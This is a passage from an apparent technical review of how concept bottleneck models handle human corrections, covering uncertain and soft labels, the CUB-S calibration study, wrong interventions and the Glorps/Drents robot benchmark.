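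They also ran a version without δ, in which they kept the "uncertain" labels and varied only the number that stood for them. When a correction entered "uncertain" as 0, the model could not tell it from "absent", and corrections helped less than with any higher number. The number used in training hardly mattered, partly because only 5% of the labels were uncertain. Higher numbers probably did better in corrections partly because of what the label means. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" is not really reporting "no finding", so any value above 0 moves the model in the right direction.

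### How much is "probably"?

The CUB bird dataset records how certain real people were, because its workers marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Researchers who feed these answers into a model years later are using recorded human labels. The labels are coarse because each word has to be converted into a number.

Collins and colleagues tried different numbers for "probably". If it stands for 0.7, then "probably blue" becomes 0.7 for blue and 0.3 for each colour the worker did not choose. (If it stood for 0.5, "probably blue" and "probably not blue" would be the same answer.) In concept embedding models trained on labels without uncertainty, the choice of number changed the accuracy after intervention, sometimes dramatically, even though the workers' answers were the same in every run.

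It can also be unclear which options the doubt applies to. In an example from Collins and colleagues, a worker looking at a beak may be unsure whether to call it dagger-shaped or pointed but entirely sure that it isn't rounded. They call this narrow uncertainty. A sensible translation would be 0.7 for dagger, 0.3 for pointed and 0 for rounded. Broad uncertainty covers every option, so even "rounded" gets some probability. One mark for the whole group of beak shapes doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the worker has.

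Reading the marks as broad made corrections substantially less useful, and Collins and colleagues suspect that it makes people look less confident than they were. A calculation using CUB's 15 belly colours supports them. If a worker marked one colour as "probably" right, the broad reading gives 0.7 to that colour and 0.3 to each of the other 14, for a total of 4.9. This implies that the worker expected the bird to have about five belly colours at once. The models received a milder version of this because the filtered list of 112 concepts keeps fewer colours. Much of the loss in usefulness in this condition probably comes from how the marks were converted into probabilities, not from the workers.

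Collins and colleagues also compared individual answers with pooled ones, which averaged the soft answers of all workers for a species. Accuracy after intervention was much higher with the pooled answers. This is surely partly because careless answers cancel out, but pooled values, like the majority vote, also depend on the species and so reveal part of the right answer. A panel of people looking at one photograph could provide the first benefit but not the second, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain would remain.

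All these results depend on which concepts get corrected. Collins and colleagues used two orders. *Random* picks the next concept blindly. *Skyline* tries out each remaining concept with the answer the person would give, then picks the one that most raises the probability of the true species. No real system could do this, since it requires knowing both the right label and the person's answer in advance. Skyline gives only an approximate upper limit because it looks just one step ahead. The number chosen for "probably" and the choice between broad and narrow affected the results under both orders, so a cleverer choice of concept would not remove the problem.

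Training on soft labels also helped on the bird data. Models trained on pooled soft labels did better both on pooled test answers and on individual answers with broad uncertainty, which were the hardest test. A moderate level of softness again worked best. Plain CBMs did worse than concept embedding models throughout, so most of the bird results are for concept embedding models.

The procedure probably makes soft answers look worse than they need to, because the person's number replaces the detector's, whatever the detector had. If a wing is black and the detector already gave that a probability of 0.95, replacing it with a cautious birder's 0.7 makes the concept value less accurate, even though both numbers indicate a black wing.

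### Models that represent their own uncertainty

Many later papers have "uncertainty" in the title, but in most of them the word refers to the model's uncertainty, not the user's. An early example is the 2022 workshop paper *Learning from uncertain concepts via test time interventions*, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to correct.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent each concept as a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. A wide distribution means the photograph leaves the concept unclear, and the model derives its uncertainty about the class from its uncertainty about the concepts. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises the method's results on birds and on AwA2, a dataset of animals. Uncertainty rose when something hid the relevant part of the photograph, and higher uncertainty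 was associated with lower accuracy. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first made interventions more effective.

In that last result, using an oracle makes the method look better than it would with a person. If a post hides the tail in a photograph, the model's prediction about the tail is uncertain, so the method selects it for correction. The oracle supplies the correct label, but a person looking at the same photograph can't see the tail.

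*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same order of correction to compare training methods. It finds that its own models generally gain more from corrections than the probabilistic ones do. The exception is AwA2, where the probabilistic model pulls ahead, but only after about eight corrections. Such tests measure the quality of a model's uncertainty by how fast accuracy rises when someone supplies the right answers.

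*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that averages over concept values instead of feeding in their probabilities. The detector predicts a joint distribution over all concepts. The program draws many sets of 0s and 1s from it, runs the label predictor on each set and averages the predictions. The label predictor receives only 0s and 1s, which also limits leakage. Because the distribution records which concepts tend to occur together, telling the model that a warbler is mainly yellow also raises the probability of a yellow crown.

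This design could easily accommodate a hesitant answer. If the birder is 70% sure of yellow, the program could set the concept to 1 in 70% of the samples and to 0 in the rest. But Vandenhirtz and colleagues set every corrected concept to its label in the dataset, and they name user uncertainty as a topic for further research, "as human interventions are not always the ground truth". *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adds the same kind of distribution to an already trained CBM, also enters corrections as fixed "present" or "absent" values. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise treats corrected concepts as known, and computes the probability of a class by summing over the possible values of the uncorrected ones.

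Averaging can also help separate real uncertainty from leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests models on artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the label. A model with soft concept values still reached high accuracy, which must have come from leakage, and rounding the values reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected. The paper then runs the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and rounds the output each time, so that uncertainty appears only as disagreement between runs. Accuracy stayed low on the data with uninformative concepts, but was higher than with simple rounding on data with ambiguous concepts. The method brought no gain on a task with handwritten digits.

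### Learning from people's disagreement

Two 2026 papers use people's doubts in training. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, work with text, such as a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might put the probability of good service at 60% because the phrase "I suppose" was rare in its training data, or because the sentence is ambivalent. More training data would help with the first kind of doubt, called epistemic uncertainty, but not with the second, called aleatoric uncertainty.

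One model has five concept detectors that share a text encoder. The lowest and highest of their five estimates form an interval, and the spread of all five measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagreed about the concept. The model was tested on CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews in which 52% of the annotations are "unknown". The separate output had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best comparison method reached 0.356, but it had not learned from the annotators' disagreement.

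Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the dataset's labels for the interventions. On CEBaB, correcting the concepts with the highest predicted disagreement raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for correcting the concepts on which the five detectors differed most. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset whose concept labels came from a language model, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points, respectively. They conclude that people with limited time should correct the ambiguous concepts first.

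That advice is hard to accept on this evidence. Three quarters of the annotations for noise level in CEBaB are "unknown", so a person asked about noise would often have to say that they can't tell. The oracle's gain is largest on the questions that people were least able to answer. The CEBaB figures are also puzzling because the experiment replaces the "top-5" concepts, but the dataset has only four, and replacing all four should give the same result in any order.

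*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) similarly trains a model to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers for each concept, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. The label predictor does not receive this value, so the model can flag a contestable concept to the user without changing the predicted label. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a language model instead of costly experts to label concepts, estimates how unreliable each label is, and accounts for this in training.

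*ReCBM* (2026) comes closest to accepting doubt as a separate input. It stores a probability and a separate uncertainty for each concept, and a refinement step uses both to revise the concept predictions. One experiment tests the effect of correcting only the uncertainty. A program first flips selected predictions to create wrong values with low uncertainty and right values with high uncertainty. It then sets the uncertainty to 1 for the wrong values and 0 for the right ones, leaving the probabilities unchanged. Both concept and label predictions improved on all three datasets, including CUB.

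With such a model, a user could say "don't rely on the tail colour here" without knowing the tail colour. Often a viewer can't honestly say more than that. The simulated user in this experiment was still a kind of oracle, because the program had exact information about which predictions it had corrupted.

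## How uncertain people are about concepts, and what their answers do to the model

In CUB, a single certainty mark such as "probably" covers a whole group of options, so the probability of each option has to be guessed. Collins and colleagues therefore asked new participants for a separate probability for each option, measured how good these probabilities were, and then fed them to concept models.

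### Ticking boxes and dragging bars

They built an interface called UElic to record how uncertain people are about concepts. It shows a photograph, one group of concepts, such as beak shape, and all the options in that group. Participants tick the options they find plausible and drag a bar for each to show how probable it is, so their answers show whether they were unsure between a few options or many.

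To build the dataset, called CUB-S, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person annotated all 28 groups for two bird photographs, which gives 4,984 soft annotations. The researchers paid $9 an hour, plus a bonus that they offered for good answers but gave to everyone.

The photographs were an atypical sample of CUB's test set. About half were ones that both concept embedding models and CBMs had got wrong in all four training runs. A person's help would matter most on these photographs, but they may also be harder for people.

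According to the README file for *CUB-S*, most of the photographs were each labelled by only one person. Where several people labelled the same photograph, their answers differed a lot, especially on wing shape and wing pattern.

### How to score a stated probability

Collins and colleagues measured each participant's calibration with a score called the expected calibration error (ECE). The usual way to calculate it is to sort the answers into bins with similar stated probabilities and compare those probabilities with the facts:

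ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |pₘ − qₘ|

Here, nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. In each bin, pₘ is the average stated probability, and qₘ is the share of concepts that were actually present. A perfectly calibrated person has an ECE of 0.

Suppose a birder gives 20 answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Concepts really present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 0.2 |
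| 20% | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Now suppose the birder also left 80 other options unticked, and none of them was present. According to the README, an unticked option counts as 0%, so these are 80 perfect answers. Each of the original bins now holds only a tenth of the total, which lowers the ECE to 0.03 even though the birder is no better at judging the doubtful cases.

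In CUB-S, someone who ticks two options in every group leaves 256 of the 312 options at 0, and many of these are easy to rule out. Collins and colleagues found that most participants were reasonably calibrated and a few were very poorly calibrated, but they warn that correct zeros for rare concepts, such as the colour purple, inflate the calibration scores.

A person can get a low ECE without looking at the photograph. If one option in ten is present overall, someone who answers "10%" to every question gets a perfect score. ECE is useful for finding people who overstate or understate their confidence, but not for finding those whose answers would help a model most.

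### Right according to whom?

To calculate the ECE, the researchers also needed to know which concepts were really present, so they used the original CUB annotations, averaged over all birds of the same species. They consider these averages much less noisy than the new answers but stress that the averages are "not definitive ground truth".

These averages describe each species rather than each photograph, so a participant who correctly reports white underparts on a black tern will look badly calibrated. Collins and colleagues attribute some of the measured error to details that participants recorded but the original labels lack. They also checked annotations by hand and found genuine mistakes.

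### Too close to 0 and 100

On average, participants underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. The birder in the table does both, since the concepts marked "20%" were present 30% of the time and those marked "90%" only 70% of the time.

Collins and colleagues think people were saving effort. With 15 colours on the screen, a participant may tick the two most likely and leave the rest at 0, even if a third colour should have got 10%. Participants rarely ticked "buff", for example, even when it was appropriate. Someone who is nearly sure may also drag the bar to 100. The most common answers were 0 and 100.

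Part of this pattern would appear even if people were perfectly calibrated, because an answer of 0 can only be too low and an answer of 100 can only be too high. If the reference labels wrongly list a few absent concepts as present, a participant who correctly gave them 0 seems to have underestimated them. Errors in the reference labels therefore make people look more overconfident than they are, but these errors can't explain why participants so rarely ticked "buff".

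Answers also peaked at 50, where the interface starts each bar. An answer of 50 may mean that the person thought the odds were even or that they never touched the bar. If someone ticks two options and moves neither bar, the answers add up to 100 and look carefully considered. The researchers see room to improve the interface, but they can't tell whether the interface caused the poor calibration or whether any crowd-sourced study would have the same problem.

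UElic does not force the bars in a group to add up to 100. Most participants averaged close to 100, but a significant number went over. A total above 100 can be sensible, since a wing can be both black and white, but it can also be a sign of overconfidence. Totals clustered tightly around 100 for eye colour and varied much more for the colour of the upperparts, which often has several correct answers.

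### What the answers did to the predictions

Collins and colleagues then replaced the models' concept values with the participants' probabilities, mostly in concept embedding models. They first filtered the 312 options down to the usual 112, which removed options to which participants had given substantial probability. If someone gave 60% to one colour and 40% to another, and the filter kept only the second, the model would receive just the 40% for the colour the person thought less likely.

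The models performed poorly with these answers. Some answers turned a wrong species prediction into a right one, and others did the reverse. The paper shows the results as curves and gives no accuracies in the text, so it is hard to say how much accuracy was lost.

The Skyline order uses the most helpful answers first, which requires knowing the true species. With participants' answers in this order, accuracy rose quickly at first but fell when only the least helpful answers were left. The answers therefore contained useful information, but using all of them was worse than stopping early. By contrast, replacing every concept with an oracle's majority-vote labels had removed all the errors.

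Upperparts colour was among the concepts that Skyline tended to select last. But Collins and colleagues also use it to illustrate how the new answers can be *more* informative than CUB's labels. An answer can therefore lower accuracy without being a bad description of the bird, as with the white-bellied terns.

Training on uncertain labels recovered only part of the loss. This is not very surprising, since the training labels came from the old "probably" marks, pooled by species, while the test answers came from individuals using a finer scale. CUB-S couldn't supply better training labels, because it covers at most 178 photographs, all from the test set.

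The study's participants saw no model output and corrected nothing, so the experiment tests the quality of their answers, not how they would work with a model. *How sure is sure?*, a news article about the study from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, reports that performance "degraded rapidly when machines were replaced with humans", which makes the experiment sound more like a contest between people and machines than it was.

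The participants were also crowd workers, not bird experts. An experienced birder would presumably know what "buff" looks like and might be better at judging a wing shape from an awkward angle. Because each person saw only two birds, one atypical bird could make a careful participant look poorly calibrated.

### Other ways to ask

Later research seems to have taken up the questions behind CUB-S more than the dataset itself. Collins returned to the work in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships*, which describes a trade-off in how much detail to ask people for about their uncertainty. Asking them to consider too many alternatives can make their answers less useful for training, while too coarse a scale makes the model's performance depend heavily on the method used to convert answers into numbers.

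UElic's tick boxes may have contributed to the excess of zeros. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research that found people asked to select all the options that apply tend to pick the first plausible one and think less carefully about the rest. The paper's annotators instead answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each class separately.

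With this format, a "no" is an answer the person chose rather than a box they left unticked. But covering one CUB photograph would take 312 questions, compared with 28 screens in UElic, and "unsure" would again need converting into a number. The extra questions would matter much less in a live system that asks about only a few concepts.

### Adjusting each person's answers

If a person's errors are predictable, a program could correct for them. The birder in the example says 90% when 70% would be right, and 20% when 30% would be right. Correcting both would reduce the ECE for those 20 answers to 0. Unlike the original CUB annotations, CUB-S records which participant gave each answer, so researchers can use it to look for such errors. Collins and colleagues suggest learning the correction from a few answers while someone uses the system, or training people to give better probabilities. They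 did not test either idea.

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a method for class labels that uses agreement with other annotators as a proxy for reliability. It measures this agreement separately for each person and each level of confidence. If someone's "90%" answers match other people's only 60% of the time, the method gives those answers less weight. It skips this personal adjustment when it has fewer than three answers to base it on.

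The method would be difficult to apply to CUB-S, where most photographs have only one annotator. Agreement can also be misleading, because a lone expert among beginners would look unreliable. In addition, an earlier step in the method adjusts the stated confidence c for the number of possible classes C:

P = c / (c + (1 − c)(C − 1))

A 70% rating for a yes-or-no concept stays at 70%. But if a program treated CUB's 15 belly colours as 15 classes, it would turn "70% blue" into about 14%. A participant who had already weighed blue against the other colours could reasonably object to that change.

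Adjusting for confidence would not correct every problem. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) distinguishes an annotator's confidence from their reliability, since a person can be very sure and often wrong. It treats disagreement between annotators as a third source of uncertainty, which recalibrating each person won't remove. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) uses a person's confidence as one factor in choosing which concept to ask them about.

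### Passing on the word "probably"

A language model can take the word "probably" as input, so no one has to choose a number for it. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* tests this with CUB's original certainty marks. The researchers gave three language models a list of the attributes a worker had marked as present and asked them to choose among seven, eight or nine species. In one condition, the list also included the worker's certainty mark for each attribute.

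Adding the marks raised macro-F1, the F1 score averaged across species, by between 1.95 and 7.84 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for two models that were also given the photograph, ranging from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.07. These two models are closer to a concept model, whose detector also receives the photograph.

The researchers also shuffled the certainty scores among the attributes in a different dataset. The models did much worse than with the correct scores, so they were using the scores and not just responding to a longer prompt. But this test used photographs of scenes and scores from another model, so it doesn't show that language models use people's certainty in the same way.

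The researchers also tested whether the workers' certainty marks could predict when a model would get the species right. For the bird photographs, the AUC was 0.56 for one model and 0.47 for another, where 0.5 is chance, so the marks barely helped predict the models' errors.

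## When corrections are wrong

The bird annotators could mark an answer as a guess, but a person who is certain and mistaken gives no such warning. If a birder firmly reports a black wing on a brown-winged bird, the model receives a 1 for "black wing", just as it would from someone who was right. Whether such a person's corrections help overall depends first on how often the concept detector was right without them.

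### The break-even point

Suppose the detector gets a share p of the concept values right and the person gets a share q right. If the person overwrites every value, concept accuracy changes by q − p, because only the person's answers remain.

This difference is the chance that overwriting corrects a wrong value minus the chance that it spoils a right one. If the person's mistakes are independent of the detector's, these chances are (1 − p)q and p(1 − q), and subtracting the second from the first gives q − p.

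Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, trained a plain CBM on bird photographs. It got about 91% of its concept values right, which leaves about ten of the 112 values wrong for each photograph. A person with 80% accuracy who overwrote every value would fix about eight of those errors but introduce about twenty new ones, so concept accuracy would fall by 11 points. The same person would raise accuracy by 30 points on a yes-or-no concept that the detector gets right only half the time.

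Errors also accumulate when a label depends on several concepts. If someone judges each of seven independent concepts with 80% accuracy, all seven answers are right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). *Measuring What Matters* includes a more extreme task, in which a model checks Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid, and the board is valid only if all of them are. Someone who judged each one correctly 99% of the time would still reject about 24% of the valid boards. A label predictor that adds up weighted concepts is less sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong concept may not shift the total enough to change the label.

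Few users would overwrite every concept. If they change only some, the effect of their corrections depends on how accurate they and the detector are on those concepts, and these accuracies can be far from the averages.

### Right answers, wrong training

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied mistakes that enter earlier, through the training labels. They flipped each concept label in the CUB bird data with a fixed probability, trained a CBM on the result, and then gave it perfect corrections. (They also tried corrupting the species labels, but wrong concept labels did nearly all the damage.)

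With clean training labels, the model identified 74.3% of the birds without help and 99.8% with every concept corrected. When 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels were flipped, accuracy with every concept corrected was 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%, respectively. At 40%, the fully corrected model was therefore less accurate than the cleanly trained model without any corrections.

The error comes from the label predictor, not the person. The predictor learned its weights from the flipped labels, and by the 40% level those weights no longer match what the concepts mean. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was one of the most influential concepts in the clean model but had hardly any weight in the noisy one, so a birder who correctly reported a grey back would barely change the sparrow's score.

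A 40% error rate is far higher than checks on real concept datasets suggest, and real labelling mistakes are not random. At 10% noise, perfect corrections still brought accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points of the clean result. Moderate labelling errors therefore harmed the uncorrected predictions much more than the fully corrected ones.

The noise also affected some concepts much more than others, so it matters which ones a person overwrites. With 20% of the labels flipped, the detector's accuracy was still about 99.0% on most concepts, but only 66.5% on a vulnerable group that made up roughly 23% of all concepts. A person with 80% accuracy would lower concept accuracy from 91.6% to 80% by overwriting every value, but would raise it to nearly 95% by overwriting only the vulnerable group.

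That calculation assumes the person is also 80% accurate on the vulnerable concepts. Park and colleagues suspect these concepts are vulnerable because their meaning is ambiguous, in which case people would probably find them difficult too.

### Entering wrong values on purpose

Researchers have tested deliberately wrong corrections since at least 2022. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) noted that even experts' interventions are rarely perfect. They had a program set randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value for the birds in CUB and the faces in CelebA. For the birds, the program set whole groups of mutually exclusive concepts at once, much as Koh and colleagues had done with correct values.

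Plain CBMs lost accuracy after only a few wrong corrections. Concept embedding models lost little accuracy after a few mistakes, but got worse as they accumulated. Corrections, whether right or wrong, barely affected a hybrid model that has additional values with no assigned meaning alongside its named concepts.

For the concept embedding models, the researchers suggest an explanation that they did not test. These models use the photograph to compute a "present" vector and an "absent" vector for each concept. If a birder wrongly switches off "black wing" on a crow, the label predictor receives the "absent" vector computed from that crow's photograph, which may still contain clues about the species.

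Part of the model's tolerance for wrong corrections may come from clues that bypass the correction. These clues help when the birder is wrong, but they are also present when the birder is right, and they are unrelated to what "absent" means to a person.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test on CUB and on AwA2, the animal dataset, with models trained at each of their noise levels. A program picked concepts at random and gave them wrong values. They describe the results in words and curves, without exact accuracies. A small number of mistakes caused only a marginal decline in models trained on clean labels, but even slight errors caused a pronounced additional loss in models trained on noisy labels. A model trained on poor labels therefore gains less from good corrections and loses more from bad ones.

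It is unclear why plain CBMs tolerated a few mistakes in this test but not in the 2022 test. One possible reason is that the earlier program changed a whole group of bird concepts at a time, so a few wrong interventions produced more than a few wrong values. Also, both parts of the earlier plain CBMs were trained jointly, while Park and colleagues mostly trained the parts independently.

Park and colleagues plot results for up to 25 wrong values per image. For the bird images, that is a little over a fifth of the 112 concepts, or about as many mistakes as an 80% accurate person would make by answering every question. But that person would also correct some of the detector's errors, which the program never does. The test is useful for measuring the damage done by a given number of mistakes, but it can't show whether a person who makes them does more harm than good.

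### The cost of a responsive model

In a linear label predictor, a larger concept weight makes right corrections more useful and wrong ones more harmful, because the same weight applies to both. With the crow's weight of 3 for "black wing", changing a wrong 0 to 1 adds 3 points to the crow's score, and changing a correct 1 to 0 subtracts 3.

Huang and colleagues observed this pattern in whole models. Their concept integrity measure describes how neatly a network's internal features divide into groups that each serve one concept. They added a term to the training of a plain CBM to encourage such groups, then compared it with an ordinary CBM and a concept embedding model, giving each first right and then wrong concept values.

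On the bird data, the new model gained almost as much accuracy from correct concept values as the ordinary CBM did, and the concept embedding model gained less. When every concept was wrong, the new model lost more accuracy than the concept embedding model. The results on the animal and face data were similar. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less information bypasses the concept values in the new model, so its label predictions depend more on the values a user can edit.

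The evidence for the link with integrity is thin. Each curve comes from one training run, and the researchers call the relationship associative, not causal. Their scores don't fit the idea especially well either. On the faces, the ordinary CBM had the lowest integrity score of the three models (0.341, against 0.367 and 0.403), yet it gained more from right values than the new model, which only came close. The simplest part of their result seems the easiest to trust, that a model whose label depends heavily on its concept values will respond strongly to whatever values anyone enters.

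The best model may depend on the user. A responsive model suits only users who are more accurate than the detector on the concepts they change. An oracle test always rewards responsiveness, so ranking models by how much they gain from an oracle may favour those whose predictions a careless user would harm most.

### Glorps, Drents and three interveners

The robot benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* compares a perfect intervener with two fallible ones on the same task. The model sorts pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents". Because the researchers invented the rule for telling them apart, they know exactly which body parts matter.

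A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points to a robot's score. Pointy feet add 8, knees take away 3 and elbows take away 2. A robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a Glorp. For example, a robot whose only scoring features are a closed mouth, a round body and a round head has 18 points. If someone wrongly reports that it has knees, its score drops to 15 and it looks like a Drent. If it also had antennae and triangular ears, it would have 30 points, and the same mistake would lower its score to 27, so it would still look like a Glorp.

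The CBM's input images of the robots are only 32 by 32 pixels, and its detector can do no better than chance at telling whether a robot has knees. Elbows are not among the seven concepts it predicts, so no correction can supply information about them. Without corrections, it classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, compared with about 88% for an ordinary neural network.

A program chose what to correct by using the detector's probabilities to estimate, for each robot, how likely an answer was to change the label. For example, if the detector gave knees a probability of 0.6 and the answer "no knees" would flip the label, the estimate was 0.4. The program skipped a robot if no permitted set of answers had more than a 0.2 chance of changing its label. For the other robots, it asked about the one concept or the set of up to three that gave the highest chance, or about all seven.

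So "all concepts" refers only to the robots the program selected. Perfect answers raised accuracy by 25.4 points on those robots and by 7.4 points over the whole test set, averaged over the three limits, so the program must have selected about three robots in ten.

The interveners were an oracle, a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received a larger picture of each robot. The last two rows of the table come from a further test in which the researchers swapped some answers.

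| Who answers | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Simulated expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

With the oracle, the first answer brought nearly all of the gain, and further answers did no harm. The simulated expert was most useful when it answered only one question. The CBM was then slightly ahead of the ordinary network, but it fell behind as the expert answered more.

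The break-even arithmetic explains why. The first question was usually about knees, where an expert with 80% accuracy is much better than a detector performing at chance. Later questions were more often about concepts the detector could identify, so the expert had fewer errors to correct and more correct predictions to overturn. With this expert, the best policy would have been to stop after one question, but an oracle curve would give a developer no reason to do so.

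The expert was less useful to some other designs. Energy-based CBMs, for example, started at 87.3% and did worse with the expert's answers at every limit, falling as low as 81.4%. A later test with the models' own answers showed that the expert's mistakes explain only part of this drop.

### One concept out of seven

The language model and the simulated expert each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but the language model's corrections helped the CBM far less. According to *Measuring What Matters*, the expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections did, and the language model's produced only 11%. These two figures apparently combine results from two lists of concepts. On the seven-concept list in the table, the CBM did slightly worse with the language model's corrections than with none.

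The reason was the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The expert was right about them 80% of the time by design, but the language model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, despite the larger picture. If the language model averaged 80% over all seven concepts, it must have been right about 85% of the time on the other six, which is better than the expert.

To check this, the researchers swapped the two interveners' answers on knees and kept everything else the same, including the choice of robots and questions. As the table shows, each intervener's result then almost exactly matched the other's original result. Swapping answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This is strong evidence, at least for this model, that an intervener's average accuracy poorly predicts how useful they will be.

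It also casts some doubt on the simulated expert, whose error rate is the same for hard-to-see concepts as for the rest. People may be more like the language model, since both they and the detector can misjudge a blurred knee or a hidden tail. If so, simulating an expert with a constant error rate overstates the value of human help. The benchmark can't show how often that happens because it included no human interveners.

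A developer could also protect the model from wrong answers about knees by making it ignore that concept. The researchers tried this by setting the concept's weight in the CBM to zero. Before any corrections, this version was more accurate than the original because it no longer depended on the detector's predictions about knees. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original, which ended up more accurate. A developer who compared only accuracy before corrections would therefore choose the version that gains little from a good expert's corrections.

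Mistakes can do even more harm when the label of interest is rare, as it often is in medicine. The researchers repeated the test with a rule under which a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, which makes 87.5% of the robots Glorps. Someone who judges each feature with 80% accuracy gets all three right for only 51% of the Drents, and any mistake makes a Drent look like a Glorp.

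Under this rule, the CBM started at 83.9% accuracy. Correcting all concepts of the selected robots raised its accuracy to 97.3% with the oracle, 90.6% with the simulated expert, and 87.5% with the language model. Labeling every robot a Glorp would also give 87.5% accuracy.

### Worse after a correction that changed nothing

To test whether the supplied answer is to blame when accuracy falls after a correction, *Measuring What Matters* fed the models their own answers. If a detector gave "round head" a probability of 0.7, the program rounded this to "present" and entered it as if a person had said so. This corrected nothing, because the model had already rated "present" as more likely.

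The table shows how accuracy changed on the selected robots, averaged over the three limits on the number of concepts. For comparison, it also shows the change when the program entered the true values. The last two rows are for a "label-free" CBM, which learns from concept labels made by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

| Model | Concepts | With its own rounded answers | With true values |
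|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | The seven in the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model | The seven in the rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | The seven in the rule | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Energy-based CBM | The seven in the rule | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Label-free CBM | Human-chosen list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free CBM | List written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

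When a program entered each model's own concept predictions as corrections, every model in the table became less accurate except the plain CBM, presumably because its label predictor already used rounded values. A user who clicked "correct" beside every concept would have had the same effect.

What goes wrong depends on the design, because an intervention replaces more than the value that the user sees:

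- A concept embedding model passes on only one of the concept's two vectors instead of the usual blend.
- A probabilistic CBM replaces a vector that it computed from the image with a general one for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the detector can't recognise, the two general vectors are nearly identical, so even a correct answer about knees tells the label predictor very little.
- An energy-based CBM predicts the label from the image until someone intervenes, and from the concept values afterwards.
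- A label-free CBM replaces the concept's score with the 95th or 5th percentile of its training scores, the workaround that Koh and colleagues had used in 2020.

The researchers conclude that the models trained on automatically made concepts rely on leakage, which any intervention removes. This is reasonable, but the control doesn't quite prove it. Moving a score from just above the middle to the 95th percentile also gives the label predictor an unusually extreme input, which could worsen its predictions even if the original score contained no hidden information about the label.

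Subtracting one column from the other gives a fairer estimate of how much the true values helped. For the concept embedding model, accuracy was 34.4 points higher with the true values than with the model's own rounded answers, but only 18.0 points higher than for the untouched model. For the energy-based CBM, the true values added 9.6 points over the rounded answers, even though accuracy was slightly lower than for the untouched model. Comparing corrected models only with untouched ones would understate the benefit of the true values.

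Wrong answers can lower accuracy even more than true values do. Over all robots, true values lowered the accuracy of the label-free CBM with the language model's list by an average of 7.7 points. The simulated expert's answers lowered it by 14.2 points, and the language model's own answers by 26.6. In this case, the loss from replacing values and the loss from wrong answers add up, and a more careful intervener would reduce only the second.

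If entering a value lowers accuracy regardless of what the value is, some of the loss in the earlier tests with deliberately wrong values may have come from the replacement and not from the mistake. The size of this effect will vary, and the losses in the table are large partly because the program selected robots whose labels could easily change. Still, feeding a model its own rounded answers takes little effort, and including this check would make experiments with human users easier to interpret.

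True values caused the same kind of harm on photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images whose seven concepts clinicians labelled, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of an ordinary CBM from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, dropped to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, and rose to 68.8% once every concept was corrected. Someone with time to correct only one or two concepts per image would have made that model clearly less accurate, even if every correction was right.

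On 25 of the bird species in CUB, correcting every concept reduced a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. This is from a single training run, but the drop is too large to dismiss. The accuracy of an ordinary CBM trained on the original answers of CUB's annotators rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Shin and colleagues had found that such answers did not help when corrections came in random order, but their model had to distinguish all 200 species, a much harder task.

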